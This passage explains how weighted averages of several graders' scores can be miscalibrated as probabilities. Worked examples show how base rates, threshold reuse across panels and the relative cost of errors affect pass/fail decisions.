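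The labels also have to come from outputs like those the panel will grade. If 90% of outputs were good instead of half, an output with one favourable grader and two objections would have a 69% chance of being good instead of 20%, so a table made for the original outputs would be badly wrong. If the graders' error rates are the same on the new outputs, the designer can correct the table without relabelling everything. The odds of a good output have risen from 1 to 9, so the designer multiplies every entry's odds by 9. This correction relies on the same assumption as the regression that Jain and colleagues used to correct their judges.

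### When the distortion matters

Miscalibration matters most when someone treats the score as a probability. If a team sums the combined scores of 1,000 outputs to estimate how many are good, the OWA in the example gives 414 instead of 500. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.38 may discard an output that is probably good.

The distortion also matters when a team reuses a threshold on another panel. Suppose a team sets a threshold of 0.35 for the three graders above. An output with one objection has an 80% chance of being good, and it passes with a score of 0.38. The team then adds two graders of the same quality and switches to weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60. An output with three favourable graders and two objections also has an 80% chance of being good, but it scores 0.32 and fails. With a threshold on recalibrated probabilities, both outputs would pass or both would fail.

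Recalibrated probabilities also make it easier to change the threshold when the stakes change. In the three-grader example, outputs with one objection have an 80% chance of being good. They should pass if passing a bad output does as much harm as rejecting a good one. If it does five times as much harm, they should fail, because an output then needs about an 83% chance of being good to pass. With a threshold of 0.5 on the raw OWA score, they fail in both cases.

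This distortion doesn't matter for a fixed panel with a pass/fail threshold tuned on labelled outputs. If outputs scoring 0.38 are labelled as passes and those scoring 0.26 as failures, a threshold of 0.35 separates them. Changing the scores to 0.80 and 0.20 and moving the threshold to 0.5 would produce the same verdicts. The team needs to recheck the threshold only if the graders, the weights, the kind of outputs or the consequences of mistakes change.
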